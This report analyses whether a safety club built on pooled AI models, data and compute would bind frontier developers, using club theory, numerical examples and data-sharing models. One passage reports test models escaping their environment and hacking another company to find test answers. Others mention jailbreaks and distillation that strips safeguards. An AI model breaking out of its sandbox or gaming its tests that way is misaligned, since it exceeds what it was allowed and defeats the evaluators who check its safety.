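# Would a safety club built on shared models and data bind the most capable AI developers?

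## What a safety club is and what it would ask of a frontier developer

A safety club is a group of companies or governments that accept common rules for building AI safely and in return get benefits that outsiders do not. One possible benefit is access to a shared pool of AI models, data, computing power and tools that members contribute. The idea draws on club theory, a branch of economics that James Buchanan started in 1965, and on later proposals for getting countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions.

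Nobody can order a sovereign state into an agreement, so a pool of shared models and data is appealing as an inducement to join. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time largely with assets they own, already have better models and data than a pool is likely to hold. Followers, meaning developers or countries whose own AI assets are well behind, have much more to gain, but a safety club most needs to change the conduct of frontier developers.

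### Public goods and club goods

Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and excludable if the provider can, without great expense, keep people from using it. Public goods are nonrival and nonexcludable. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus gives the examples of satellite positioning, which a hiker can use without taking signal away from anyone else, and the eradication of smallpox, which protects people whether or not they paid for it. A club good, such as a toll bridge, is also nonrival, at least until it gets crowded, but it is excludable.

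Safe AI development is largely a public good. A careful developer also protects its rivals' customers and people in countries with no AI industry, and it can't charge them for that protection. Carelessness can likewise harm outsiders. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts how in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to their test. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety "a global public good" because the risks are global; Gardels reprints their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The economic consequence is free-riding, in which developers benefit from others' care without contributing their share.

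The word "largely" is needed because some safety is an ordinary product feature. A bank will pay more for a model that does not make things up, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) counts reliable AI as an unmet market need. Developers have their own reasons to supply that kind of safety. A club has to give them a reason to supply the rest, such as delaying a profitable release because of a danger that would fall mostly on strangers.

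Access to a model is different, because it can run short and the owner can withdraw it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the same blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, but each use takes a little more computing power, which becomes scarce when demand is high. On 2 June 2026 the developer Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with very strong hacking and defensive skills, to European bodies including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and Europe regained access only on 1 July.

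A model's owner can restrict access to it only while keeping its weights, the numbers that training produces, private. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model, and it changes from a club good to very nearly a public good.

### A club to enjoy something and a club to produce something

Buchanan's example was a swimming pool. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that the members have to decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit, and that each answer depends on the other. In a club with *n* members and a pool of size *s*, each member gets a benefit *b*(*s*, *n*) and pays a share of the cost, *C*(*s*)/*n*. The benefit grows with the size of the pool but shrinks once the pool becomes crowded. The club looks for the *s* and *n* that maximize each member's benefit minus their share of the cost. People who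 already have a good pool at home probably won't join. The club loses only their fees, because their private swimming doesn't affect its members.

*Green Clubs*, by the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), studies voluntary environmental programmes such as ISO 14001, a management standard that 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted by 2010. These programmes aim to get their members to produce a public good, such as cleaner air or water, beyond what the law requires. In return, members may use a respected label. The label is a club good because only members may display it and one firm's use doesn't diminish another's. Fees are usually nominal, and most of what a member pays is the cost of following the rules. In this report, "dues" means everything that membership costs, including compliance.

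A safety club belongs with these voluntary programmes. Its purpose is a public good, safer AI, but it would attract members by offering a pool of shared models and data, the sort of benefit that a Buchanan club exists to enjoy. This creates a circular problem that a green label largely avoids. The pool is only as good as what members put into it, so the developers that the club most wants to attract are also the ones whose contributions would make it attractive.

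The recommendations that Gardels reprints suggest what a club might require of developers. Developers would undergo independent audits before release, and the auditors would have access to their staff, systems and records. For models above a warning threshold of capability, developers would also have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm, and states could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved it. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. This makes sense as risk management, but it puts most of the obligations on the frontier developers, who have the least use for the shared models and data. Weaker rules would attract more of these developers but achieve less. Potoski and Prakash find the same tension between strict rules and high membership in environmental programmes.

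Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, sets out four conditions for a successful club:

1. There is a resource, of the public-good type, that members can share.
2. The arrangement benefits each member, even after dues.
3. Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
4. Membership is stable, in that no one wants to leave.

A pool of models and data could supply the shared resource. Every member must also come out ahead, but a club can always meet that condition by leaving out any developer that would not. A dozen developers behind the frontier could share models, easily exclude outsiders and stay together for years. They would meet all four conditions while the most dangerous systems were still being built elsewhere. The conditions therefore test whether a club holds together, but a safety club must also include the developers whose behaviour creates most of the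 risk.

The wording "exclude or penalise" also covers two different threats. Exclusion withholds something the club provides, so it hurts only those who wanted it, while a penalty takes away something the outsider already had. Nordhaus based his own climate club on a penalty, a tariff on imports from countries that stay out.

### Three proposals to pool AI

The three proposals closest to a safety club mostly had other aims. The earliest comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which sketched four possible international bodies. One of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it to societies that the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would jointly fund it. Frontier developers would be suppliers, selling access or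 taking funds to build suitable systems, much as drug companies sell vaccines to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that was one of the plan's models.

Safety rules are a minor part of the plan. "More speculatively", Ho and colleagues write, the Collaborative could offer membership and access to its technology to countries that join a regime of responsible conduct, for instance by regulating more strictly or limiting military AI. They add that it might have to require members to join such a regime, to keep dangerous technology from spreading. This is the outline of a safety club, but the countries it would attract are those that lack frontier AI, and it gives a company that already has frontier AI no reason to accept restraint.

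The paper, several of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, expects that another of its four bodies, a joint laboratory for safety research, would have trouble negotiating enough access to companies' models because those models matter so much to the business. It also says that a governance club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

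The blueprint that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 starts from a different concern, the fear of dependence. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The blueprint proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to keep up alone, pool computing centres, researchers and costly expert-labelled data to train their own frontier models. Members would get guaranteed access to these models. One option would scale each member's access and licensing rights to its contribution of money, machines, data or people.

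So members would contribute resources, but the blueprint states no safety rule as a condition of access. It treats responsible development as a strategic goal and a way to recruit researchers who dislike working in secret. The club would deliberately exclude the United States and China, because members want to stop depending on them. The blueprint does foresee some influence on the leaders. Members would carry more weight in negotiations over global rules, and competition for scarce researchers might push other developers towards better practice. That may happen, but the leaders could ignore the club's example and bargaining without breaking any promise.

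Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey restated the case in August 2026, after the summer's events. Hatz also co-wrote the blueprint, so the two texts are closer to two versions of one proposal than to independent support for it. The new version adds energy to the resources to be pooled and relies on distributed training, a set of techniques that lets data centres in different countries work on a single model. Sweden, for example, might contribute low-carbon electricity, while other countries might contribute larger stocks of chips.

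Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give safety much more prominence than the blueprint does. They argue that a country has a say in how a model is trained and tested if it helps build the model, but not if it merely rents it. But the safety would come from members' control over their own model, and access does not depend on obeying a common rule. They concede that none of this makes a partnership "safety-leaning by default". They also put Europe's operational AI computing power at roughly a tenth of America's and expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030.

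These plans were mainly meant to build capacity, so it is no criticism that they would leave the leaders unbound. However, they are weak evidence that shared resources could persuade a company at the front to accept limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, similarly suggests that sharing AI resources could draw in states that are not at the forefront of development. It passes on one suggestion for the leaders, that benefit sharing may appeal to those who want a larger share of the world market. That would give them a reason, perhaps a good one, to supply a pool, but it does not mean they would need what the pool contains.

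### What "bind" means, and who signs

A club would face two problems in binding a frontier developer, which Potoski and Prakash call recruitment and shirking. The developer may decline to join, or it may join and enjoy the benefits while quietly neglecting the rules. Recruitment requires benefits that outweigh the demands of membership, and the usual remedies for shirking are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

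A pool could in principle serve both purposes, since a club can threaten to expel a member that cheats. The threat works only if the member values access to the pool. A frontier developer that joined for another reason, such as to please its government or improve its reputation, would lose little if it were cut off from models weaker than its own. The club would then need another way to enforce its rules.

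The two problems also interact, because strong enforcement can deter firms from joining. Potoski and Prakash note that firms fear a programme will tighten its standards after they have joined, when leaving has become expensive. I expect this fear would be acute in AI, where fixed rules would soon be useless.

There are also two kinds of possible member, companies and the states that govern them. A company that signs on its own behalf can usually withdraw when it chooses. A state that signs can write the rules into law and impose them on every developer in its territory, even unwilling ones, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed how fast a government can change what a frontier developer does with its model. But international law, as Nordhaus stresses, rests on consent, so someone would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to join, just as they would a company.

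A frontier developer and its government may have different interests. The government might value things the company does not need, such as allies' cooperation or assurance about what a rival power is building. The company might welcome common rules that its government refuses to sign. An offer that fails with one could succeed with the other, so a club that wants to reach the developer can approach either.

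### Who needs a pool least

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep the weights of those models private. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download, are some months behind, though the exact gap depends on the measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match scores the proprietary frontier had reached earlier. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and itself estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of closed models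 from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A lag of three or four months may not matter for many commercial uses, but a frontier developer has already surpassed models that old. The models in a pool stocked at the open-weight level would therefore be of little use to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though its data or tools might still be useful.

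The same figures limit what a pool can offer followers. A follower that stays out of the club can still use every open-weight model in the world, free and without signing any safety rules. The pool's models would have to be better than those to be worth any dues, and at present most of the better models belong to the frontier developers.

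## Whether joining pays, for a leader and for a follower

Economists treat a club as voluntary, so a developer joins only if it expects to do better inside than outside. Fraser and Hollander (1990), in *On Membership in Clubs*, quote the rule from a textbook by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler: what a member gets from the club and its other consumption "must exceed the utility associated with non-membership status". For a developer that owns assets *a* and could use a pool *P* contributed by the other members, the rule becomes

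*v*(*a* + *P*) − *v*(*a*) > *d* + *L*

The left side is the value of the developer's own assets combined with the pool, minus *v*(*a*), the value of those assets alone. On the right, *d* is the dues and *L* is the profit the developer loses when rivals use what it contributes. The developer's outside option is *v*(*a*), which is what it has if it stays out. For a follower, *a* includes the open-weight models it can download without joining.

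### Substitutes and complements

Suppose, for illustration, that assets of *x* are worth 10√*x*, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and that the other members offer a pool of 64. Joining raises a follower's assets from 36 to 100 and their value from 60 to 100, a gain of 40. It raises a leader's assets from 225 to 289 and their value from 150 to 170, a gain of 20. Suppose also that the follower's dues are 15 and the leader's are 30, because the rules proposed so far fall mainly on the most capable models. The follower then has a net gain of 25 and the leader a net loss of 10, before counting any loss to rivals.

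The pool in this example is a substitute, because a unit of it does the same work as a unit the member already owns. A complement makes the member's own assets more valuable. If the pool instead raised each member's original value by 30 percent, the follower would gain 18 and the leader 45. After the same dues as before, the follower would be 3 ahead and the leader 15, so the leader would have the stronger reason to join. Shared accident reports might work like this, since a developer with more products in use has more to protect.

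| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Own assets | 36 | 225 |
| Value outside the club | 60 | 150 |
| Dues | 15 | 30 |
| Gain if the pool is a substitute | 40 | 20 |
| Net of dues | 25 | −10 |
| Gain if the pool is a complement | 18 | 45 |
| Net of dues | 3 | 15 |

The leader's refusal in the substitute case depends on its dues and the size of the pool. If its dues were 15, like the follower's, it would gain 5 by joining. With dues of 30, it would break even once the pool reached 99. A club could therefore persuade the leader to join with lighter rules or a larger pool, but lighter rules would provide less safety, and leaders own much of what would enlarge the pool.

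Fraser and Hollander proved a related result for households with the same tastes and different incomes. If using the club does not reduce the value of an extra pound of private spending, there is an income above which everyone joins and below which everyone stays out. If the club does reduce that value, because it substitutes for private spending, the cutoff can fail, and the members may include some fairly rich and some fairly poor households. All their households pay the same price per visit, which the rich can more easily afford. A safety club would require more from its best-supplied members, so even if it made their own resources more valuable, that gain would have to be large enough to offset the extra contribution.

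### What rivals gain

The example has so far left out *L*, which companies seem to take seriously. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024) quotes the European Commission's view that companies share too little data because they lack economic incentives, "including the fear of losing a competitive edge".

Suppose the leader and the follower both join and contribute everything they own, alongside the other members' 64. Each can then use 325 and has a value of about 180. This triples the follower's value, while the leader gains 30, just enough to cover its dues, and loses its entire lead.

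How much that lost lead reduces the leader's profit depends on the market. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The paper uses this model to study racing, but the same profit rule can be applied to sharing. If a pool raised the leader's capability by one unit and the follower's by three, the leader's profit would fall if α were less than three times β.

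*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models two firms that use data to cut their production costs, with each extra data point helping less than the last, and then compete for customers. When their products compete, a firm gains from full sharing only if its rival holds more than a certain fraction of the combined data. That fraction rises as the products become more alike and as the learning task gets easier. It is one third when similarity is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical products, and the learning task is the easiest the model allows, in which the costs that data can save fall in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* data points. In the example, the other members hold 22 percent of the combined total, so the leader would refuse to share if they were a single rival.

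Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the firms bargain over how much data to share. The smaller firm always shares all of its data. With the same similarity and the same easy task, a firm with ten times its rival's data shares roughly 0.2 percent of its own. A leader might therefore join a club and contribute almost nothing.

Unequal access could protect the leader's position. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) design a contract in which the firm with the most data receives the whole pool and the others receive only enough to keep relative market shares unchanged. Every firm's profit then rises by the same percentage. They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 data points among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8 to 68 percent. The gain was smallest with two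 very unequal firms and an easy prediction task, because a dominant firm learns little from its rivals' data.

Equal percentage gains can leave a follower too little to cover its dues. If the leader in the example used the full 325, its value would rise by about 20 percent. The follower's value could then rise only from 60 to 72, a gain of 12 against dues of 15, so it would stay out. The leader would still barely break even. Colin-Mourre and colleagues do not include dues, and their firms differ only in how much data they have, so their contract solves the problem of rivalry but does not fully settle whether a firm would join.

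### How a club unravels

One refusal can lead to others. In another invented example, four developers with assets of 225, 100, 64 and 36 pool everything and each pay dues of 60. The pool of 425 is worth about 206 to each of them. After dues, the three smaller developers are ahead by 46, 66 and 86. The largest gains only 56 before dues, less than the 60 it owes, so it leaves.

The other three now share 200, worth 141 to each. The developer with 100 gained 106 while the largest was a member but now gains only 41, so it leaves too, reducing the pool to 100. The developer with 64 gains 20 from that pool, a third of its dues, so it also leaves, and the last developer has nobody to share with. The club unravels because the best-supplied member leaves first, and the next-best-supplied member then gains too little from the smaller pool to stay.

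A payment of 4 to the largest developer would have saved the club, and the other three had almost 200 between them to offer. Clubs of unequal members can therefore survive if those who gain most compensate those who gain least. The payment would have to be larger, perhaps much larger, once the largest developer took into account what it would lose by giving away its lead.

A club also unravels only if members can take their assets with them when they leave. In federated learning, participants train a shared model while keeping their raw data on their own systems, so they can withdraw the data when they leave. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how participants tend to leave once they have a satisfactory model. Their data become unavailable, which can make the shared model less accurate and leave more work for those who remain. A club could prevent this loss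 by keeping copies of everything members contribute, but a leader would then have more reason not to join, because it could never take its contribution back.

Club members whose data differ can do better on their own, even if they aren't rivals. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, imagine hospitals that each want to estimate an average for their own patients. Combining results reduces random error but adds bias, because the patients differ. Three hospitals with five samples each do best together, which lowers their expected error from 2 to 1.3. If they have 25 samples each, combining raises the error from 0.4 to 0.8, so they do best apart.

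If one hospital has 25 samples and two others have five each, the large one would slightly prefer to work with one of the small ones, which would cut its error from 0.40 to 0.39. But the small hospitals do better with each other, so they pair up and leave the large one out. Donahue and Kleinberg also show that everyone will stay if each member can choose how much weight to give every other member's results. Even then, when a hospital with 300 samples joins three with 30 each, the small hospitals reduce their error by about 19 percent and the large one by only about 2 percent, a gain that modest dues would outweigh.

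*Club theory* (Sandler and Tschirhart, 1997) lists mixed memberships, in which members differ, among the field's main advances since the early 1980s. According to Brueckner, efficiency in the standard model requires different types of people to form separate clubs, so that each type can have the facilities it prefers. Mixed clubs become worthwhile when different types need each other to produce something. *Clubs in general*, a chapter in Cornes and Sandler's 1996 textbook, reports that some mixed clubs are stable, but that their members do no better than in separate clubs of similar people. A club of leaders and followers therefore needs the two groups to contribute different things, such as models from one and specialised data or cheap electricity from the other.

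The same reasoning suggests that leaders should pool their assets with each other. Three developers with assets of 225 would each gain about 110 from full sharing, far more than any of them could get from followers. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, two firms with equal amounts of data always gain from sharing unless their products are identical. A club of leaders would include the developers whose conduct matters most. But they would own the entire pool and could share it without adopting any safety rules, so no outsider could make access conditional on restraint.

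### Joining as insurance

A leader that would lose by joining today might still join in case it falls behind. Suppose the leader in the substitute example thinks it has a 40 percent chance of becoming a follower. Its expected net gain from joining is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 25 = 4, so membership looks worthwhile. Any chance above about 29 percent would make the expected gain positive.

But the leader can also wait. If it can join later on the same terms, it avoids the loss of 10 while it leads and still gains the 25 if it falls behind. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 25 = 10, compared with 4 for joining early. Joining early is better only if latecomers face an extra cost of more than 15, which would more than double a follower's ordinary dues.

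A club could impose such a penalty, but it might not want to enforce it. The club exists to bring developers under common rules, so turning away a former leader that now accepts them would defeat its purpose. The calculation also assumes that the leader falls all the way to the follower's position. A company that has fallen a few months behind a rival still has its data, staff and computing power, so a pool would be worth much less than 25 to it. Insurance is a reasonable motive for a leader whose position is fragile, provided the club can set a heavy penalty for late entry and is willing to enforce it.

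A club's rules can give a leader stronger insurance than its shared models and data can. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states deciding whether to sign a treaty that stops a race. It concludes that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may still want to sign, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks the race is to end in disaster. If the leader still hesitates, the state that is behind can offer concessions. The leader benefits because its rival also has to stop, and this benefit would be just as large if the two states shared no models or data.

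### Joining to write the rules

Early members usually have more say over a club's rules. A leader could use that influence to bring the rules closer to its existing practices, which would lower its dues. In the substitute example, the leader would gain from joining if its dues fell from 30 to below 20. Rules that suited the leader might also be burdensome for its competitors, which would partly offset *L*.

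Frontier developers have shown interest in this role. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that follow them. After AI executives met G7 leaders, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

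In these plans, the leaders supply the technology, and access to it gives followers a reason to comply, which could work well. The plans offer leaders influence and perhaps a larger market as reasons to join, not access to a pool of other members' models.

The leaders also disagree about who should make the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each may hope to shape the body he proposes, but whichever governments choose, some leaders will have to accept an arrangement they did not want.

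Axios adds that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. The chance to write the rules is therefore a plausible reason to join. But a club could also gain a famous member by adopting rules that the member already follows, which would change little about how anyone builds AI.

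### Keeping the rules after joining

A developer that joins may still cheat. A simple model from August 2026 puts the two decisions side by side. Its author gives membership a value *V*, following the rules a cost *C*, and secret cheating an extra gain *G*, less the cost *H* of hiding it. A developer that the club sanctions loses *F*, which could be a fine or the loss of a licence. The chance of a sanction is *p*₁ for a cheat and *p*₀ for an honest member that the club punishes by mistake. Staying out is worth zero. Two margins then have to be positive:

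- Joining: *V* − *C* − *p*₀*F*
- Following the rules: (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* − (*G* + *C* − *H*)

A larger fine deters cheating, but it also puts off honest developers, who might be fined by mistake. The author's example sets *V* at 0.48, *C* at 0.20, *G* at 0.35 and *H* at 0.10, and gives a cheat a 50 percent chance of being fined and an honest member a 6 percent chance. Any fine between 1.023 and 4.667 then deters cheating and still leaves honest developers better off joining. At a fine of 1.46, honest membership beats both cheating and staying out by 0.192.

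Membership is worth more as the club grows. In the model, *V* rises linearly with coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that the club includes and can verify, and reaches 0.80 at full coverage. The figure of 0.48 assumes 60 percent coverage. At a fine of 1.46, a developer gains by joining once coverage passes 36 percent. Below that, each developer does better by waiting for others to join.

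A leader that values membership less than a typical developer does can be modelled by halving the added value of full coverage, from 0.80 to 0.40. Its joining margin is then −0.048, so it would stay out. A smaller fine would not fix this, because the leader would join only if the fine were below 0.667 but would cheat if it were below 1.023. At the original fine, it would join only if coverage reached about 72 percent. Leaders that together hold more than 28 percent of frontier capacity could keep coverage below that level by staying out.

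More accurate enforcement would help more than a different fine. If the chance of punishing an honest member fell from 6 percent to just under 4 percent, a narrow range of fines would again meet both of the leader's conditions. Accurate audits therefore help a club attract a leader as well as control it.

The author says the numbers are illustrative. The model covers one developer making one decision with fixed values, assumes that each increase in coverage adds the same amount, and leaves out interactions between the values. The author chose a starting point where the two margins are equal, and a different one could make either fail first. The author also has no formal training in game theory and used AI to question the reasoning and check the calculations. The arithmetic is correct, but setting the value of staying out at zero overlooks an important benefit to outsiders. If a larger club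 is more valuable because it makes the world safer, outsiders enjoy that safety too, so only benefits that the club can withhold from them should count towards *V*.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar pair of tests to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Here the difficulty is the cost of monitoring rather than the size of a fine. There must be enough monitoring to make a secret advance unattractive to each country, but it must not cost more than either gains from the agreement. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, so the leader has time to respond if it discovers cheating. To deter cheating, monitoring must then be able to expose a secret advance at a rate of about 0.032 findings a month, and the countries are willing to pay for a rate of up to 0.056.

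This margin shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, because a cheating follower could catch up faster. By month 19, the required monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the price rules out cooperation from the start. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint between companies is also harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

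Gan's results also count against pooling computing power. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month, well above the 0.056 that the countries would pay for. Gan assumes the payoffs, and a valuable pool could raise what both sides would pay for monitoring. But a club that shares computing power to attract followers would still give the leader less time to respond if one of them cheats.

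## What the pool could hold and whether outsiders could be kept from it

A frontier developer has a reason to join a club if the pool makes the developer's own assets more valuable or contains something it always needs more of. To enforce its rules through the pool, the club must also be able to keep outsiders from using it and cut off a member that cheats. Few AI resources meet all these conditions.

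*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the resources that groups can hold in common into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The table divides these more finely and leaves out energy, which a club would mostly use to run computers. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Resource | Does a frontier developer have a substitute? | Would it complement what the developer owns? | Can a club deny it to outsiders? | Can a club take it back? |
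|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models | Yes, a better one | Hardly | Only while the weights stay private, and then imperfectly | Access yes, copied weights no |
| General training data | Yes | Hardly | Rarely | No |
| Specialised data | Often not | Yes | Yes, if the data stay with their holder | Only future data |
| Computing power | Yes, but it wants more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tools and test sets | Yes, its own | Somewhat | Secret tests yes, published methods no | Only new ones |
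| Reports of incidents and attacks | Only for its own models | Yes | Yes, at a cost to members | Only future reports |
| Early access to others' models | Usually | Mainly for safety testing | Yes, with leaks | Yes |

### General models and general data

Without the frontier developers, a club could fill its pool with open-weight models or slightly better ones, which trail the frontier developers' best models by months. A frontier developer might use one to save money on routine work, but it already has small, cheap models of its own.

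Followers would want a pool better than the open-weight models, and the club would then have to keep it from outsiders. Keeping the weights private is not quite enough, because anyone who can put questions to a model can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies went through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking, and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. In the agencies' view, this made development much faster and cheaper.

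A club with members in many countries would open more such routes and could also make the world less safe. Meserole told a US House subcommittee that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Still, the best open-weight models remain behind the frontier, so restricting access does delay outsiders. A follower might well pay dues for a lead of a few months, though the club would have to keep renewing the models to maintain it.

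A pool of general training data would be even less useful to a leading developer. Frontier developers already train on text and images from much of the public web, and outsiders can collect the same material. Garrido-Merchán points out that copying a dataset does not use it up, but that cleaning, documenting and hosting it takes continuing work. A club could do that work for its members, which would help a small developer, but a leader already has staff for it. Some groups don't try to exclude anyone. The BigScience workshop, for example, trained large language models on publicly funded supercomputers and released them under an open licence.

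### Specialised data and computing power

Specialised data are more promising, because a frontier developer can't gather hospital records or readings from factory machines off the public web. Such data could make its models better at diagnosis or at running a plant. A developer with a strong general model would also get more out of the same data than one with a weak model.

The holders can also keep control of their data. A hospital, for example, could use federated learning without handing over its records. Garrido-Merchán describes two kinds of body that could act as gatekeepers. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data and must act in the interests of the people the data describe. In a data cooperative, the members own the operation, as they do in a credit union.

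Government records fit this arrangement less well. Many are public, so a club could not keep them from anyone. Citizens might object to a club sharing confidential records, such as tax files, with any AI company.

However, a frontier developer can get specialised data without a club by paying a hospital group or a manufacturer directly. A club would gain much leverage only if its members' governments stopped data holders from supplying outsiders, and the holders would then lose some of their best-paying customers. The leverage would also fade, because a developer that has trained on a set of records keeps what its model learned from them, and expulsion would deny it only future records. A steady supply of new machine readings would therefore give a club more lasting influence than an archive, however large.

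Computing power is the easiest resource to withhold, because its owner can cut off a member within minutes. Economists would call it a private good, since only one user can occupy a chip at a time and one member's use leaves less for the others. A leading developer can always use more computing power, and its better models let it get more out of each hour of it.

The followers, however, have little computing capacity to spare. Europe's operational capacity is about a tenth of America's. Several companies share the American total, so Europe's capacity could still matter to one of those companies. For example, if a developer controlled a fifth of American capacity, adding all of Europe's would increase its computing power by half. But Europe's own users would presumably need most of that capacity. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that distributed training lets countries combine the chips they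 have but doesn't give them more, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models.

A leading developer can also rent chips on the open market, so the club's offer of chips is worth only the discount, or the priority access when chips are scarce.

Another problem with offering computing power in return for restraint is that it helps the leader build more capable models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests pooling computing power for intensive safety testing, so that developers don't neglect tests for lack of resources. That is a better use, but a club could not easily confine the benefit to safety, because a developer that runs its tests on the club's chips can use its own chips for training.

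### What frontier developers already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to a club of frontier developers. Its executive director, Meserole, listed its members in June 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is the company behind Grok, which the American agencies count as a US frontier model.

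In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains, it covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate models and the people behind them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously.

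The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and details of security weaknesses. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a scientist or an attacker.

Leaders have good reason to trade this kind of information. Each company sees mainly the attacks on its own models, and an attacker who has broken one model can try the same trick on the next, so a rival's reports add to what a company knows. Sharing its own reports gives away little, because a list of jailbreaks helps a competitor protect its model but not overtake anyone. In the terms of the earlier example, the pool is a complement and *L*, the profit lost to rivals, is small.

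The Forum also requires little of its members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists three criteria for admission: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The second is a kind of safety rule, but it concerns what a company has already done. The sharing agreement is voluntary. The Forum has not published its full text, and the progress update mentions no penalty for a member that withholds a finding.

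The Forum therefore shows that fierce competitors will pool information that protects them all. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept restraint in return, because the agreement, as the Forum describes it, doesn't require any company to delay a model. The first criterion also excludes followers, the developers that a safety club's pool would attract most easily.

Tests are harder to share than reports of attacks. Developers publish many of their safety methods, so a club can't withhold those. But a test set has to stay secret, because a model that has trained on the answers will pass whether or not it is safe. Each additional user makes a leak more likely, so a test set, unlike a published method, becomes less reliable as more developers share it. A leading developer would have its own tests but could still gain from other labs' tests. Felstead notes that testing by another lab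 can catch blind spots that one company's staff share.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead calls this an example of how labs can collaborate, and notes that it covered only models already released. Other researchers could have paid for access to the same models, so the exchange was valuable mainly for the companies' expertise, and perhaps for the precedent. Testing before release could change what a company puts on the market, but it would also show a competitor the unreleased model.

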